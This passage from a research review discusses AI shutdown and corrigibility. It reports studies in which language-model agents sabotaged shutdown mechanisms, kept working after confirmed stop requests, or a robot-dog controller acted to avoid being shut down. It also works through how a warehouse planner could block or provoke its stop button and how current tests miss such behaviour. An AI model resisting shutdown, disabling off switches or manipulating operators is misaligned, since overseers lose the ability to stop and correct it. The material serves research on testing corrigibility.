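Other results from the same experiment support LeCun's argument that guardrails work in unfamiliar situations where trained behavior may not. Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with 3 billion parameters to park the car. It succeeded in every episode they replayed from its training, but in only 15.6% of the new scenarios, and it was unsafe in 77.1% of the new scenarios.

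### Hard constraints and prediction errors

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Pixels to Proofs*, using simulated robot arms, that a hard constraint works only as well as the predictions it applies to. One arm had to keep a joint's angle within limits, another had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimeters, and in a third task two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. A network learned from labeled images to recognize states that broke each constraint, and the planner had to avoid those states.

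Nath and colleagues tested each planner about 35 times on each task. Every planner they gave this constraint was safe in every attempt at the joint task, but the other two tasks were harder.

| Planner | Cube: safe | Cube: safe and finished | Rope: safe | Rope: safe and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Constraint on the predicted path | 25–31% | 22–28% | 69–78% | 61–69% |
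| Constraint with error margins | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

The middle row covers two versions of the planner, one of which also had to stay close to situations in its data. Both had a hard constraint but broke the height limit in at least 69% of the cube runs because the arm didn't move exactly as predicted. Nath and colleagues therefore measured the errors of the world model and the network that recognizes violations, and made the planner leave a safety margin for them. This added little computing time, but in the rope task the planner reached its goal less often than the unconstrained one, which always did.

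The statistical guarantees in both papers assume that new situations resemble the ones used to calculate the error margins. A planner makes this assumption less likely to hold because its search tends to find the model's errors. Kim and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover all the candidates in a search at once. They also assume that obstacles stay still while the planner looks ahead, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a supervisor walking toward a stop button.

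These results are encouraging for guardrails that designers can express as physical limits. For example, designers could use the same methods to keep pallets out of the aisle that leads to the button. The methods don't stop a robot from waiting for the supervisor's lunch break, because no physical limit rules that out.

The rule that a vehicle must always be able to brake safely is also useful for shutdown. A planner with a compensation term may start moving a dangerous load just before someone stops it. A similar rule would let the robot start only if it could set the load down safely. The rule would still depend on the robot having enough power and time to stop safely.

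### Agents that can disable an off switch

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a planner with a learned world model can affect its own stop button. The closest tests use planners that know the rules of a small simulated world perfectly, such as the agent in Holtman's car factory.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested planners that look nine steps ahead on a grid. In one task, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. It can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and fails the task. Turner and colleagues tried to achieve this with a penalty for changing what the agent is able to do:

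$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Each $Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could pursue one of 30 randomly generated goals after action $a$. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown changes nearly all of these numbers. The penalty therefore discourages disabling the switch, even though no term in it refers to the switch.

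Only two of the five planners with penalties of this kind left the switch alone. Two others failed because their penalties counted only losses of ability, and staying on isn't a loss. The fifth failed because it compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for just one step. If the only extra goal is to stay on, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now still has a value of 249, because the agent could disable the switch one step later, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. The two successful planners compared acting with doing nothing until the ninth step, by which time the idle agent is off.

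Turner and colleagues had some success with penalizing an effect instead of listing forbidden methods, the same idea as penalizing any reduction in the chance of a shutdown. Their task doesn't show whether the penalty would keep a planner from provoking a shutdown, because the shutdown came automatically.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an off-switch task in which an agent walks through a warehouse corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped. It can disable the interruptions by taking a longer path over a button. The learning algorithm A2C learned to do so, while Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different way to keep agents from learning to avoid interruptions. When someone stops the agent, its inputs switch to a simulation in which it seems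 to carry on and earn rewards.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) later gave language models text versions of these grids without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on the off-switch task because it walked straight onto the shutdown tile. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. A test of shutdown therefore has to check that the agent understands what the tile does.

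Trained agents have also behaved as in the blocked-aisle example. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a "child" agent earns its own rewards, which a "mother" can interrupt, and the child can switch her off. If the reward for caring about her is less than about 0.82 times the child's own reward, the child switches her off without breaking the rule about her requests. Once they could no longer refuse shutdown requests, many of Hudson's small networks similarly disabled the tile that sent them.

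### A test for planners

Researchers could test a planner directly by building the warehouse example in a simulator. The planner would learn its world model from recorded runs and receive a picture of the finished job as its goal. It could push a pallet into the aisle or swerve at the shelves, and a simulated supervisor would respond. The stop button should send a request that the robot can ignore, because if the button cut the power, the test couldn't show whether the robot would disobey.

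**Obedience.** The experimenters press the button in randomly chosen runs, whatever the robot has done, and record how often it stops.

To measure prevention, the test compares how often the robot blocks the aisle in two versions of the warehouse. In one, pressing the button stops the robot. In the other, the supervisor presses a dummy button just as often, and it does nothing. A pallet can end up in the aisle by accident, so only the difference between the two versions counts as prevention.

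**Provocation.** They make the same comparison for swerving at the shelves.

The experimenters can also give the planner three complete plans (leaving the button alone, blocking the aisle and swerving) and record the cost it assigns to each. If blocking has the lowest cost but the robot never does it, the search has failed to find that plan, and the robot has an incentive to prevent stops that a better search would reveal. If leaving the button alone has the lowest cost because the world model doesn't predict any stops, the robot is safe only until the model learns to predict them.

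The table shows what the earlier calculations predict when the penalty for disobedience is above 10, the probability of a press is 0.2, and blocking or swerving takes an effort of 0.5. Unless otherwise noted, the training data include stops, and the planner looks ahead to the end of the job and receives no credit for stopping.

| What the experimenters change | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Blocks the aisle |
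| No stops in the training data | Leaves the button alone |
| Horizon of a few seconds | Interferes only when a press is imminent |
| Short horizon, plus a critic trained on past stops | Blocks if a pallet is close by |
| Credit of 5 for stopping | Blocks the aisle |
| Credit of 9 | Leaves the button alone |
| Credit of 12 | Provokes a press |

Some of the training data should also record a stop as zero movement and some as commands that have no effect, since this choice may determine whether the model can learn about stops at all. Another set of runs could replace the fixed credit with utility indifference and add errors of known size to the compensation. In these runs, the robot should start blocking when the compensation overstates the utility lost by carrying on by more than 2.5.

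Such a test would take about 300 runs per setting to show that a behavior occurs less than 1% of the time, assuming it never occurred in those runs. That is about as many as Kim and colleagues used in total. Their parking simulator would be a reasonable place to start, since it already has a planner, a learned world model and other vehicles to steer around.

### Language models that receive a shutdown notice

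Researchers have tested shutdown much more often in language models than in planners. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The researchers used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. With no advance warning about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs. When the researchers warned the model that a shutdown notice might come and told it to obey the notice, compliance rose to 84%. Compliance reached 100% when they added that allowing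 shutdown took priority over everything else, and stayed there even when they told the model that a newer one would replace it.

With the priority instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time. All three models always complied when the notice came after they had finished the problems. Google DeepMind concludes that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own, so small differences in phrasing seem to matter a great deal.

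Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extends the test to a physical robot. A language model used a robot dog's camera to steer it on patrol. Pressing a large red button would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw someone press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it.

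*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tests a much wider range of situations. The method takes a record of an AI agent at work, cuts the record off at some point, and inserts a request to stop. The agent can check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests, using 150 software tasks, six kinds of request, ten positions in each task and seven models.

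Failure to stop was fairly rare, averaging 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real software developers. Rates differed widely between models, as the table shows for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest average. The last column comes from a separate test, where stopping was a mistake because the stop request was fake and had been hidden in a file or other data that the agent read.

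| Model | Kept working, signature check available | Kept working, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

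Much of what looks like resistance may be doubt about who is asking. Fable 5 kept working in 23% of tests where it couldn't check the request and in none where it could. But in the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain everything. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 once treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster.

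### What carries over to planners

Two of these findings resemble the warehouse calculations. Models resisted while a task was unfinished and complied once it was done, as LeCun expected of the coffee robot. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason for resisting, and the planner also loses 10 by stopping because its task is unfinished.

Language models may resemble planners only superficially. A language model's stated reason isn't necessarily what caused its behavior, and in more than half of the failures on one benchmark, the models gave no reason. The behavior could come from training that rewarded finished tasks or from ambiguous instructions. For a planner, researchers can compute whether the unfinished job makes blocking worthwhile.

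Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about what the clearer instructions had changed. One argued that the models still recognize that avoiding shutdown helps with their task, but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that the results show only a narrow, task-specific version of this reasoning and are no longer evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

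Even the narrow version is enough to cause trouble in a planner. The clearer instructions work like a penalty above 10 for disobedience, which makes the warehouse robot stop when asked but leaves it with a reason to block the aisle. The DeepMind test couldn't detect this effect, because the models had no way to influence whether the notice came. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their test, where an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The experiments by Cullen and colleagues come closer to measuring whether models try to prevent shutdown, since their models could give up some of their score to make an early shutdown less likely.

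How often language models comply with or resist shutdown is therefore weak evidence of whether a planner would leave its shutdown button alone. Fake requests are a problem for planners too, because the problem concerns the signal and not the agent's motives. A planner that accepts spoken or written stop requests needs a rule for whose requests count. Obeying everyone would let a stranger or a planted message stop it, but obeying only signed requests would make it ignore a bystander who shouts that someone is in the way.
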